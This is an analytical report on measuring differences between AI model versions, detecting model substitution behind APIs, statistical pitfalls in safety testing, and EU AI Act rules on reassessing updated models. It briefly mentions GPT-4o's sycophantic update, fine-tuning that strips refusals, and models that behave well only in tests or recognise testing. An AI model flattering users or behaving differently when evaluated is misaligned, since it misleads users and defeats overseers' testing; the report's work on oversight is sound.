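*d* = Σᵢ |*C*ₒ,ᵢ − *C*ₐ,ᵢ|

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single change because it counts every domain and because successive updates in the same direction add up. This is useful for a model like GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated many times. If a developer compared each update only with the previous one, the model could become very different from the tested version without any comparison showing a large change.

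The second measure compares the models' answers question by question. It uses CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement), which comes from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). On a multiple-choice question, each model gives every option *o* a probability, *p*₁(*o*) or *p*₂(*o*). The observed agreement is the chance that both models pick the same option, averaged over all questions:

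*c*_obs = average of Σₒ *p*₁(*o*) *p*₂(*o*)

Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

*c*_exp = *p̄*₁*p̄*₂ + (1 − *p̄*₁)(1 − *p̄*₂) × average of 1/(*m* − 1)

Here *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and *m* is the number of options. Suppose two versions each get 80% of four-option questions right and are always certain of their answers. Then *c*_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If they give the same answer to 95% of the questions, CAPA is 0.86. If they agree on only 70%, CAPA is 0.13, barely more than for two unrelated models, although both versions score 80%.

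A fixed cut-off for CAPA is risky because the score reaches 1 only when both models are certain. For example, suppose a model assigns 70% probability to the right option on every question and 10% to each of the three wrong ones. Its observed and expected agreement with an exact copy of itself are both 0.52, so its CAPA is 0. A regulator would need to compare an altered model's CAPA with the score the original gets against itself.

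Capability profiles and comparisons of answers can give different results. If a new version answers as before up to some level of difficulty and does much better just above it, its profile changes a lot but its answers change only a little. The reverse happens when changed answers cancel out, as many of GPT-4's did on the medical exam in 2023. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles for general-purpose models because comparisons of answers depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. That makes sense for their question but is less helpful for safety claims. A capability profile would probably have missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o's April 2025 update, which changed how the model tended to behave rather than what it could do. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of such tendencies but leave it to future work.

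Measuring either difference takes a lot of testing, so they also consider proxies: the cost of the modification, the computing power, the amount and variety of data, and the number of parameters changed. They propose testing each proxy by modifying several models by different amounts and checking whether it predicts the change in the models' profiles. They expect no single rule to cover every method, since some fine-tuning methods achieve more with the same computing power, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. The problem is bigger for safety, because Qi and colleagues showed that a handful of harmful examples can undo a model's refusals, and no practical limit on data or computing power would catch so small a modification.

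Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for any of these measures, because they regard it as a policy and legal choice and had no data on how many altered models would count as new under each option. This is fair, but without a threshold a developer can measure the distance between two versions and still not know whether it is large. Choosing a threshold is easier for a specific claim, because the developer can ask how much change would make that claim false.

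### Which model is an API serving?

Customers and outside researchers often can't tell whether the version has changed, because an API usually returns only text. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) use a two-sample test to detect changes. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the API, then uses the answers to test whether the copy's output distribution, *P*, equals the API's, *Q*.

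The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

Here, *y* and *y*′ are two answers from the trusted copy to one prompt, *z* and *z*′ are two from the API to the same prompt, and E is the average over many such pairs. The function *k* counts the positions at which two texts have the same token or character. If the distributions are the same, answers match across the two sources as often as within each source, and the MMD is zero. Because samples are noisy, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the MMD each time. If the real MMD is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are the same.

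The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, this test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked copies. It was also more likely than not to detect fine-tuning after 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints (each one model offered by one provider) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven produced output distributions that differed from those of Meta's published parameters. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But a large MMD doesn't always mean worse answers, since on coding problems MMD was only moderately correlated with differences in accuracy.

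Providers may also try to avoid detection. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that text classifiers did no better than chance at distinguishing 8-bit copies from the originals. Gao and colleagues' test lost power when the provider swapped the model on only some requests. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much either, because a system prompt can make it give another name.

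Some APIs also return token probabilities, which contain much more information than the text alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. This test can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Running it hourly on one endpoint would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints. Of those changes, 34 affected models with published parameters, which customers might expect to be the most stable. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a specific change, though one said it made changes regularly.

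In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned token probabilities. Their method works without these probabilities. It looks for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the output, so that a tiny change to the model can change which one appears.

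Substitution can also distort published research. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of access to commercial models, whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They audited 24 endpoints from three resellers, and 11 failed a test that identifies models by their answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on medical questions through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Models accessed through resellers appeared safer in some tests and less safe in others. Under one type of jailbreak, Gemini's harmfulness score was 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a researcher using a reseller would have thought the model safer than it was.

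One reseller's "GPT-4o mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 42.9% on a set of difficult science questions, close to GPT-4o mini's 44.6%, but on competition mathematics it scored 3.3% to GPT-4o mini's 14.4%. Similar scores on one benchmark, even a hard one, are therefore weak evidence that two versions are alike. Zhang and colleagues also tried Gao and colleagues' test on substitutions they had set up themselves, and the test missed 18.67% of them. They warn that passing the test doesn't prove an endpoint is genuine.

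The same test can also raise false alarms. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ran it on honest endpoints after changing the system prompt, temperature or supporting documents, and it reported a difference in 29 of 30 trials. The outputs had changed, but a customer who suspects fraud wants to know only about *w*, and the test covers the whole pair (*w*, *c*) in the earlier notation. Their own method instead uses obscure factual questions that the genuine model reliably answers the same way, even if the answer is wrong. It raised no false alarms in the same 30 trials and flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on commercial resale platforms.

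Making a test more tolerant of legitimate variation can make it miss real substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) recalibrated Gao and colleagues' test to accept a range of legitimate settings. With 200 requests, the recalibrated test had no power to detect a provider that swapped the model on 10% of them. The paper's own method detected the main substitutes between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the request settings. But under one set of conditions, it never detected an older Qwen release that replaced the newer one on 10% of requests, even with 400 requests. The choice of prompts also affects detection. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that one kind of prompt revealed a 4-bit copy of a small model while another didn't.

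### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

Testing for identical outputs makes sense when a provider has promised the same model. It makes less sense for comparing a near-final checkpoint with the release version, which are known to differ. With enough data, the test will find a statistically significant difference even if it is trivial. If there is too little data, the test will miss a serious difference, and the developer may report the result as evidence that the versions behave alike.

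Suppose a new version produces no harmful answers in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. So 300 trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of one in a hundred. This is a simple case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Fang and colleagues use to allow for the genuine model's inconsistency. As a rule of thumb, if there are no failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

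Comparing two versions takes more data still. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of prompts per version must be about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Reliably detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 prompts per version. A developer that used only 300 would miss the doubling more than 80% of the time, and could then truthfully report no significant difference.

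A non-inferiority test assumes that the new version is unacceptably worse unless the data show otherwise. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) defines it as a test of whether any loss relative to the reference model stays within a margin chosen beforehand. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a common decision rule, under which the new version passes only if the upper limit of the 95% interval for the loss is below the margin. With too little data, the interval is wide and the new version fails.

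The table applies both kinds of test to invented results. The margin allows the failure rate to rise by less than one percentage point, and the intervals are approximate.

| Prompts per version | Failures, old → new | Change in points (95% interval) | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 → 3 | 0 (−1.6 to +1.6) | No | Not shown |
| 3,000 | 30 → 30 | 0 (−0.5 to +0.5) | No | Yes |
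| 3,000 | 30 → 60 | +1.0 (+0.4 to +1.6) | Yes | Not shown |
| 100,000 | 1,000 → 1,100 | +0.1 (+0.01 to +0.19) | Yes | Yes |

The test for a difference gives the same result in the first two rows, although only the second has enough data to support applying the old result to the new version. In the last row, the test detects a real difference that is too small to matter under this margin. If both versions truly fail 1% of the time, a developer needs about 1,550 prompts per version for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a one-point margin, and about 6,200 with a half-point margin.

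The result depends on the margin, so the developer has to choose it before seeing the data. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a margin of two points of accuracy and advises a smaller one where a wrong action would have serious consequences. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions inside language models, used a seven-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the researchers had seen the main results. All five comparisons fell within that margin, but the paper describes the finding as exploratory because the margin was chosen late.

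A margin that suits one use may be much too wide for another. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia, which used a margin of eight percentage points. The difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9, so the trial succeeded. If a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, the same margin could allow a new version that gives them more than 8% of the time.

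A developer needs to show that the new version isn't much worse if it claims the model can do something, and that it isn't much better if it claims the model can't do something dangerous. For o1, OpenAI could have set a margin for hacking scores and tested whether the release version exceeded the near-final checkpoint by less than that margin. The test would be valid only if refusals weren't hiding what either version could do.

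Developers can learn more from the same number of prompts by giving both versions the same ones and comparing their answers to each. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses only the questions on which the versions' scores differ. Let *b* be the number that only the old version gets right, and *c* the number that only the new one does. If accuracy hasn't changed, each of these *b* + *c* questions is equally likely to count toward *b* or *c*.

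Suppose two versions each answer 1,000 questions with about 50% accuracy, and *b* is 60 and *c* is 40. The new version is two points worse, and the chance of a split at least this bad from 100 fair coin tosses is about 3%. If we compared only the overall scores, a two-point drop would look like noise. Kübler and colleagues found that their method could detect drops as small as 0.3 points with a large set of questions. Their test is designed to detect a decline, so passing it doesn't show that the versions perform the same. But a developer can use the same paired data in a non-inferiority test, with a narrower interval than the unpaired scores would give.

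### Testing many snapshots and releasing one that passes

All these calculations assume that the developer chose the version before seeing its results. But developers test many snapshots during training and use the results to decide what to do next. If they keep going until a snapshot passes and then release it, the pass is much weaker evidence than it looks, because they would never have released a snapshot that failed.

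Suppose every snapshot truly fails 2% of the time, and the developer requires at most one failure in 200 trials. The chance that a given snapshot passes is

0.98²⁰⁰ + 200 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. With ten independent snapshots, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.09)¹⁰, or about 61%. The system card could then report a failure rate of 0.5% or less for a model that fails four times as often.

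Real snapshots aren't independent. They share most of their training and are often tested on the same prompts, so they tend to fail on the same ones, which would lower the figure from 61% towards 9%. Some snapshots may also be better than others, in which case picking the highest scorer does improve the model. But its score will still tend to overstate its performance, because the highest score is usually partly due to chance.

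This criticism came up in 2025 over Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, which describes running the same evaluations on many snapshots. A more serious worry was that training guided by a set of tests might correct a model's behaviour only in those tests. Anthropic researchers replied that they hadn't trained the model to pass a fixed set of alignment tests, and that they gave less weight to tests whose results had influenced training. They agreed that searching for problems until none turn up has a similar weakness, and they hadn't reserved any tests for the end.

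The usual remedy is to hold back some tests and run them once, on the version chosen for release. In the example, a snapshot that passed the first test by luck has a 9% chance of passing a fresh one, so the chance that a bad model gets through falls from 61% to about 5%. A developer can also make the first test stricter. If it requires zero failures in about 260 trials, the chance that any of the ten snapshots passes is about 5%.

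A fresh test gives less protection if the developer keeps retrying. Suppose that after each failure the developer trains ten more snapshots and writes another fresh test. After five such rounds, the chance that a bad model has passed is about 24%. A system card should therefore report how many snapshots the developer tested and how many times a candidate failed the final test, along with the released version's result.

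New prompts also help less if they closely resemble the old ones. A model that has learned to behave well in one kind of invented office scenario will probably pass another 200 of them, regardless of how it behaves in a real office. A model that can tell when it is being tested may pass any number of new tests. Some tests, such as studies with human participants, are too slow to repeat on the final version.

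## European Union rules on when a changed model needs a new assessment

Comparing two versions of a model shows how much it has changed, but not whether it needs a new assessment. For developers who sell in the European Union, that depends on the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, and on two non-binding documents about how to apply it.

The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Its strictest duties for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) summarise these duties. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations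 (FLOP, the arithmetic steps in training), and the Commission can add other models. The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, making three rules in all, each for a different kind of change.

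| Change | Where the rule is | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer updates its own systemic-risk model | Code of Practice, Measure 7.6 | Something materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable | New assessment, before release if the change is deliberate |
| An outsider modifies someone else's general-purpose model | Commission guidelines | A significant change, with a third of the original training compute as a guide | The outsider becomes the provider of the modified model |
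| Anyone changes a high-risk system | AI Act, Articles 3(23) and 43(4) | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | New conformity assessment |

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Act has little detail on how to assess a model, so the Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice, which it published on July 10, 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part for systemic-risk models, which the drafters expected to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

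Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. Companies that don't sign must tell the Commission's AI Office how else they intend to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They may also get more requests for information, as the law firm Clifford Chance notes in *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025).

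In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 signatories at the start of August 2025, by which time Meta had refused to sign.

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Some requests covered safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mondaq reports that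 a second set, on training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that a request doesn't establish a breach. It is therefore too early to know how strictly the AI Office will apply the rules on updates.

### Two meanings of "model"

The Code's glossary gives "model" two meanings. When a developer assesses risk, the word generally refers to all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any versions in wide use. When a developer compares one model with another, "model" refers to a single version.

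Versions can differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, so a version here is roughly a pair (*w*, *c*) in the notation used earlier. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share parameters but have different safeguards, so they would be two versions of one model.

Under the broad meaning, a developer cannot assess only the product with its filters on. The assessment must also cover any helpful-only version, even if customers never get it, because someone could steal that version or strip the safeguards from the public one.

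The narrow meaning prevents a developer from taking capability scores from one old version and refusal rates from another, then comparing its new model with a combination that never existed. But the drafters didn't specify which version of the new model has to pass the comparison. A new product might be no more dangerous than the old one even though its helpful-only version is much more capable than the old helpful-only version. A careful developer would compare the new product with the old one, and do the same for the helpful-only versions.

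### What goes into a Model Report

Before releasing a systemic-risk model, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. Under Measure 7.1, the report describes the model's architecture, capabilities and training, and how these differ from those of the signatory's other models. It also includes the system prompt, describes each version that is on the market, in use or about to be released, and explains how the versions' risks and safeguards differ.

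This would have prevented some, but perhaps not all, of the confusion over o1. The near-final checkpoint that OpenAI tested wasn't for sale, so it might not have appeared in a list of marketed versions. It should have appeared under Measure 7.3, where developers describe how they ran each evaluation and how scores compare across versions. The chapter has no specific rule on when results from a near-final checkpoint apply to the released model.

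Measure 7.2 requires the developer to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and how much safety margin it has allowed. The developer must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this explanation "would no longer hold". Most published claims about models do not include such conditions.

The drafters didn't require the conditions to be measurable, so a developer could write that its case for release lapses "if capabilities increase significantly". That would add nothing to the general rules on updates. A better condition would use the risk tiers that signatories define under Measure 4.1, which must be measurable and include at least one tier the model hasn't reached. For example, the case for release might lapse if any version scores above 60% on a named set of laboratory questions, or if the developer connects the model to laboratory equipment.

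Under Measure 7.3, the developer also outlines how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months and how future versions may differ in capabilities and tendencies. This should give the AI Office some warning of large changes.

Signatories give the AI Office the report with only the redactions that national security law requires. They publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so an outside researcher may be unable to find out which version a result came from.

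### When a changed model needs a new assessment

Under Measure 7.6 a signatory updates its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the case for accepting the risks. The chapter gives five examples:

- One of the developer's own lapse conditions has come true.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer.
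- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- New developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, such as much better testing methods.

Only the second example requires a change to the model or its setup, and it covers both *w* and *c*. GPT-5.4 Pro probably had the same parameters as GPT-5.4 Thinking, but its extra computation could still call for an updated report if it materially increased the model's capabilities. Under the last example, a report can go out of date even if the model hasn't changed.

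If a deliberate change that the developer plans to release triggers a new assessment, the developer must complete the assessment and update the report before the release. Otherwise the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to do both. The assessment has four steps: identify the systemic risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and, if they aren't, add safeguards and repeat the process. The developer doesn't need to repeat earlier work that is "still appropriate".

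That exception is sensible, since a new system prompt doesn't require another study of what the model learned about chemistry. But the chapter sets no general standard for the bridging evidence used to decide which old results are still appropriate. A developer could rely on a comparison with too few prompts to detect a serious change, and it would be up to the AI Office to notice the flaw.

A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it first submits an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The AI Office might therefore receive the detailed test results after the new version is in use.

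Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, on the strength of a full assessment. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model within a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk identified.

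Every updated report needs a changelog with a version number, the date, and an explanation of what changed and why. OpenAI's revised o1 card, which kept its original date at the top, would not have met this requirement.

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o predates the Code, but it illustrates how much Measure 7.6 depends on what the developer already knows. The update made the model much more sycophantic. This was a change in the model's tendencies, and it might bear on harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. But OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and expected the update to be subtle, so it could have concluded in good faith that nothing material had changed and released the update without a new assessment. It had clear grounds for an assessment only after the update's release.

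Signatories' monitoring after release should catch some of these cases. At a meeting in July 2026, the AI Office told signatories that data on how people use a model can feed into its risk assessment, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Monitoring can help signatories fix or withdraw a bad update sooner, but it can't replace testing before release.

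### The test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

A full assessment is slow compared with how quickly some models are replaced. The drafters considered at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations, while OpenAI once moved its chat-latest alias to a new model after 27 days. Appendix 2 of the chapter therefore gives developers a less demanding process for a model that is no riskier than one they have already assessed.

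The developer first needs a "safe reference model", which has to meet three conditions:

1. It reached the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it went through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
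3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

Under the first condition, an older model, such as one released in early 2025, can serve as a reference even if it was never assessed under the Code, as long as nobody has good reason to think it dangerous.

The developer then compares the new model with the reference, separately for each systemic risk. The new model is "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it passes three tests:

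1. **Scenarios.** The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. **Scores.** On light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, the new model does no better than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The developer can ignore small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. **Other differences.** The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

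If *s*ᵢ is the score on benchmark *i* and ε is the negligible margin, the second test requires

*s*ᵢ(new) ≤ *s*ᵢ(reference) + ε for every *i*

This is the right direction for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. But equal scores on a small test are weak evidence. If both versions score 60% on separate samples of 300 questions, the new one could still be almost 8 points better. Appendix 2 requires a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error, which should rule out treating this result as a pass when an 8-point difference would matter.

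A model that passes for a given risk needs no independent outside evaluation for that risk, and the developer doesn't have to give outside researchers special access to study it. A model that passes for every risk is also exempt from the six-monthly updates. The developer still needs a Model Report, in which it must justify using this route.

If the reference model later loses its status, perhaps because of a serious incident, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. During that time, people could be using a model whose main safety argument no longer holds, although a serious incident might require an updated report sooner.

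A sequence of small updates is harder to handle. If each new version could serve as the reference for the next, "negligible" gains could add up unnoticed, as they could across GPT-4o's successive updates. It isn't clear whether the Code allows updates to be compared this way, because a reference model must have had a full assessment, and a model that took the lighter route may have skipped parts of it. Developers can avoid the problem by comparing every update with the last fully assessed version.

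### An update with the same scores and weaker refusals

Suppose a developer has fully assessed version A of a model, and the AI Office has the report. Customers complain that A refuses harmless chemistry questions, so the developer trains version B to refuse less often. The developer tests both, using helpful-only variants of each for the two benchmarks so that refusals don't affect the scores.

| Test | Version A | Version B |
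|---|---|---|
| General ability | 78% | 78% |
| Questions about biological weapons | 61% | 61% |
| Gives harmful answers to jailbroken requests about biology | 2% | 15% |

Version A qualifies as a safe reference model. Version B passes the test on scores, provided there were enough questions. It probably passes the test on scenarios too, because the developer had presumably already considered a malicious user with a jailbreak, and that scenario has only become more likely.

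The third test depends on why the developer considered A acceptable. If A had the capability to help someone build a weapon, and the developer was relying on refusals to prevent this, B fails because a known change in the safeguards has made harmful answers more than seven times as common. A separate filter that catches 95% of harmful answers from either version would reduce the rates to 0.1% and 0.75%, but the ratio would be the same. The developer would have to show that a rate of 0.75% does not materially increase risk.

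If the developer had instead shown that even the helpful-only version of A couldn't give an attacker meaningful help, weaker refusals would matter much less. B could still be similarly safe for biological risk, because its extra answers wouldn't help an attacker much. So the same update can pass or fail depending on what the developer claimed in the original assessment, and a developer that never stated its claim precisely can't apply the test.

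If B fails, the developer can't sell it in the EU without first finishing a new assessment and updating the report. The developer can probably reuse A's capability results but has to test the safeguards again. Outside evaluators also have to examine the biological risk, unless the developer has searched properly and can't find qualified ones. B may still count as similarly safe for other risks, such as loss of control, if the training didn't affect them.

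A weakness of the third test is that it covers only differences the developer knows about. The required benchmarks measure capability, so a developer that ran nothing else could truthfully report no known difference between A and B. Other parts of the Code make this harder, because the more a signatory's risk decision depends on its safeguards, the more thoroughly it must test them, including against jailbreaks. Appendix 2 would still be stronger if it required developers to compare refusals as well as benchmark results.

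### When a changed model legally becomes a new one

The Code covers when to reassess a model, while the Commission's guidelines of July 18, 2025 cover whether a changed model is legally a new one and who is responsible for it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will enforce the Act according to its own interpretation.

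The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin "at the start of the large pre-training run" (quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). Anything the same developer does to the model after that run, including fine-tuning after release, is part of the same lifecycle. Only another large pretraining run produces a new model. GPT-4o therefore remained one model through all its updates if, as seems likely, OpenAI never repeated the pretraining.

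The European Commission's April 2025 consultation draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*, differed in separating "distinct models" from "model versions". A developer's update to its own model could create a distinct model if it used enough computation. For systemic-risk models, the draft presumed a significant change in risk if the update used more than roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold for classifying a model as systemic-risk. Each distinct model would have needed its own risk assessment, while a new version only "may warrant" one.

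That threshold was fixed, so it would have mattered more as models grew. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, an update using 3% as much compute would have crossed it. Long reinforcement learning runs, which now account for much of the improvement between versions, might well have crossed it too. The final guidelines apply the compute threshold only to those who modify another developer's model, as *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, shows.

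Developers must still reassess their updates after the change, since the duty to manage systemic risk covers the whole lifecycle. The change may even help, because a developer can't argue that its duties ended with the release. But it removes a trigger that the AI Office could have checked with arithmetic. The remaining trigger is the Code's "materially undermined" standard, which applies only to signatories, and the developer is the first to judge whether it has been met.

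Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the Act. Clifford Chance suggests that such a model could keep this extra time even if its developer modifies it after August 2025, because it is legally still the same model. The guidelines are unclear on this. If this is right, a developer could change a product a great deal over two years before having to meet the Act's requirements for it. Outsiders would struggle to tell which models qualify, since companies rarely disclose whether two products share a pretraining run.

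Some documents do have to cover individual versions. The Code's transparency chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), requires signatories to update a model's documentation for new versions and to keep the old documentation until ten years after the model's release. The Commission's template for summarising training data has a field for "versioned model name(s)". The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) entered four names for Apertus 1.5, covering a base version and one trained to follow instructions in each of two sizes.

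### Outside modifiers and the one-third threshold

A third party that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission judges this case by case but generally presumes a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third party that doesn't know the original compute can use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for a model with high-impact capabilities, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for other models, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

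Few modifications come close. Take a model with 100 billion parameters whose training used 10²⁵ FLOP, so that the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Someone fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or three million tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁶ = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

which is nearly two million times too little. Even much heavier training would fall short. The K2 Team's whole midtraining phase used about an eighth as many tokens as its pretraining, so an outsider who repeated it would still be well below a third.

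One objection to a compute threshold is that a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour a lot. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A compute threshold would miss nearly all the harmful fine-tunes described earlier, but it could catch a large, harmless project to teach a model another language.

The Commission relies on training compute mostly for practical reasons. It concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for capability but considers it the most suitable measure for now, partly because developers can estimate it easily. The April draft described benchmarks as too immature to classify models reliably. The Commission's research centre has since proposed ways to measure changes in behaviour directly, but without setting thresholds.

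A high threshold also protects small developers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those who modify someone else's model become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and then they only have to document their changes and new training data. A threshold low enough to cover fine-tuning on ten harmful examples would also cover a hobbyist fine-tuning a model on recipes, who shouldn't need compliance staff.

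For systemic-risk models, much of the burden falls on the original developer rather than on whoever modifies the model. Signatories need safeguards that hold up well enough against fine-tuning attacks, and their tests must match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model. For a model whose parameters will be public, this should mean fine-tuning it for dangerous tasks before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Such testing addresses deliberate misuse better than regulating every fine-tune, because someone who wants a dangerous model is unlikely to comply with the rules.

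A company can weaken a model's refusals without noticing, and below the threshold the provider rules don't require it to check. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (Orrick, 2025) points out that the Act also doesn't require the company to tell the original developer what it changed, so original developers need other ways to get this information. Requiring companies to rerun a few safety tests on any fine-tune they offer to the public would cost little and would fill most of this gap.

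### High-risk systems and changes planned in advance

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include those used for hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis, have no compute threshold. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Providers often do this check themselves.

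Under Article 43(4), a system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after the system has reached the market or entered use that meets two conditions:

1. The provider didn't foresee or plan the change in the original conformity assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

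Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants using another developer's language model, which it accesses through an alias. The developer points the alias to a new version, and the tool starts ranking older applicants lower. If the company hadn't planned for the switch and the tool no longer meets the accuracy or data requirements, this is probably a substantial modification, even though the company changed nothing. Pinning the model to a fixed version would have prevented the switch.

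Small fine-tunes can also count as substantial modifications. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over its provider's duties if the system remains high-risk. A recruitment agency that makes the tool discriminatory by fine-tuning it on a few hundred of its own past decisions could become responsible for the whole system, despite using almost no computation. This partly answers the objection to the one-third threshold, but only for high-risk uses.

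Article 43(4) has an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also cover the measures that will keep the system compliant. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts similar change plans for medical devices.

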